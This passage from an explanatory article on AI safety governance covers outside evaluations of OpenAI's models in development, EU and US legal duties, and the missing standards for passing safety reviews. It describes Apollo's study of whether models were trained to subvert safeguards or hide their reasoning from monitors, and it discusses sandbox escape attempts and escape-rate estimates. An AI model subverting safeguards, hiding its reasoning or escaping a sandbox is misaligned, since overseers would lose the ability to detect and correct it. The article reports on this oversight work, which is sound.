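| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests used after training | Can't publish results about models that only staff use |
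| Goodfire | The model's internal activity during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Unlike an ordinary audit before release, these assessments let evaluators examine models still in development. METR can run tests on relevant checkpoints from the RL run, read records of its training and choose its own priorities within the agreed scope. It might find failures that OpenAI's own monitoring missed, while the company can still change the model.

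Apollo has a team of six for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in staff use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question affects how reliable the other answers are. If models can hide this reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts in staff use might mean that they made none or that nobody noticed.

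Apollo's evaluators have some protection against pressure to soften their findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something its staff told Apollo. Readers would then know that information is missing, though not necessarily what it is.

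The evaluators' access is still limited. thezvi points out that the projects are short, that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and that the company limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI had worked closely on METR's report about Hugging Face. They said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman publicly promised much more.

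The former employees know the company well but are in a dispute with it. The published terms still support their main complaint, because an evaluator with a fixed list of records can't follow a lead as freely as an employee could. OpenAI describes the projects as a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

### Legal duties before and at release

The law now covers some of the development process, but it focuses on release. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold based on computing power, which can happen before training is complete. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also agree to run lighter evaluations at planned points in development. Before they put the model on the market, they must complete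 a full risk assessment and submit a report to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and publish a report on each new model when they release it.

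| Law | During development | At release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notify the Commission; run lighter evaluations at planned points | Complete a full risk assessment and report to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Follow a published framework that covers internal use; send the state summaries of internal risks | Publish a report on the model |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, builds on California's approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. *Certified Safe* proposed requiring companies to get a regulator's approval before they start training, but none of these laws does so.

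OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets the EU and California rules. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28, before the Hugging Face incident. It covers the risk that developing, storing, using or deploying the company's most advanced models will contribute to severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

Its assessment process is narrower than that definition suggests. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models used internally, where the risk is that a model will evade oversight. OpenAI "may" assess risks during development, but the main evaluations come before deployment. METR's second concern, that an employee could deliberately misuse an unreleased model, doesn't clearly fall under this process. The framework separately covers the security of unreleased weights, with encryption,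 access logs and approval by more than one person.

The high threshold for harm leaves another gap. A serious break-in at one company could kill no one and cost far less than $1 billion, yet reveal a weakness that a more capable model could exploit with much worse results. A review of development needs to consider near misses, as aviation safety does.

On September 9, California's governor signed two more AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits. The same day, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. It said it had reconsidered some of the California bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

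### Judges, delays and pass marks

Companies still make most of these decisions themselves. Hatheway compares AI with medicine, where drug companies run clinical trials but must follow a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. AI companies own most of the computing power needed for thorough tests and employ most of the people who can run them. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly use companies' own safety frameworks to hold them accountable. This makes the problem more pressing, because many of those frameworks are loosely worded.

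David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and said better rules wouldn't be enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks the company moves too quickly from one launch to the next. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several independent systems to stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees that people determined to get round a rule will usually find a way.

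A dissent report would test that culture. If its writers regularly find serious faults and leaders sometimes use their vetoes, outsiders will have some reason to trust the process. A long series of approvals would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the safety cases were good or that nobody wanted to delay a run. Publishing the number of safety cases submitted, changed and rejected would help, even if the cases had to stay confidential.

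Reviews also take time. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow down releases, and it has already paused training and held back GPT‑6.1 Astra. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) summarises a November essay in which the company says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. If they don't, a careful company could lose customers to them. That is a good reason to have common rules but not to skip a review, because the people an escaped agent harms have no say in the competition.

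A developer can reduce delay by matching reviews, like tests, to the size of the change. A small update to a model in the same sandbox, for example, wouldn't need a whole new safety case. METR's minimum, a capability test before widespread staff use, would add only one review to a typical schedule.

There is still no agreed standard that a model must meet to pass. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author previously worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, describes a US programme for testing models before release. The programme was officially voluntary, but in practice companies needed the government's approval, and officials didn't seem to know what standard they were applying. The author argues that officials will keep refusing approval until they have a standard. Inside a company, managers who want to launch may instead decide that whatever result they got is good enough.

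OpenAI has thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and if it can't rule out that a model has crossed one, it may act as though the model has. Its governance framework treats the result of a single elicitation attempt as the least a model can do. Staff can use these rules to decide when they need stronger safeguards, but the rules don't specify how strong those safeguards have to be. If a model tried to escape a sandbox a thousand times and never succeeded, its true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and no published standard specifies whether that is low enough to begin a run.

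The company has proposed using perplexity to decide when such standards should apply. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and developers calculate it from the loss:

**perplexity = e^(average loss per token)**

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of about 6.7. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. Before taking a model past the first threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient and, above all, that it could still monitor the model.

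Perplexity is easy to measure at every checkpoint, so developers could use it to decide when to stop for a review. It is much less suitable as the only trigger because, like the loss, it shows little about particular skills. Developers would also have to use the same text and split it into tokens the same way for their figures to be comparable.

Agreement on the evidence would have to come from several companies or a regulator. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to define what counts as high-quality evidence and how rigorous safeguards should be. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Companies would still write the rules for their own reviews, but outsiders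 could compare each decision with a published standard.
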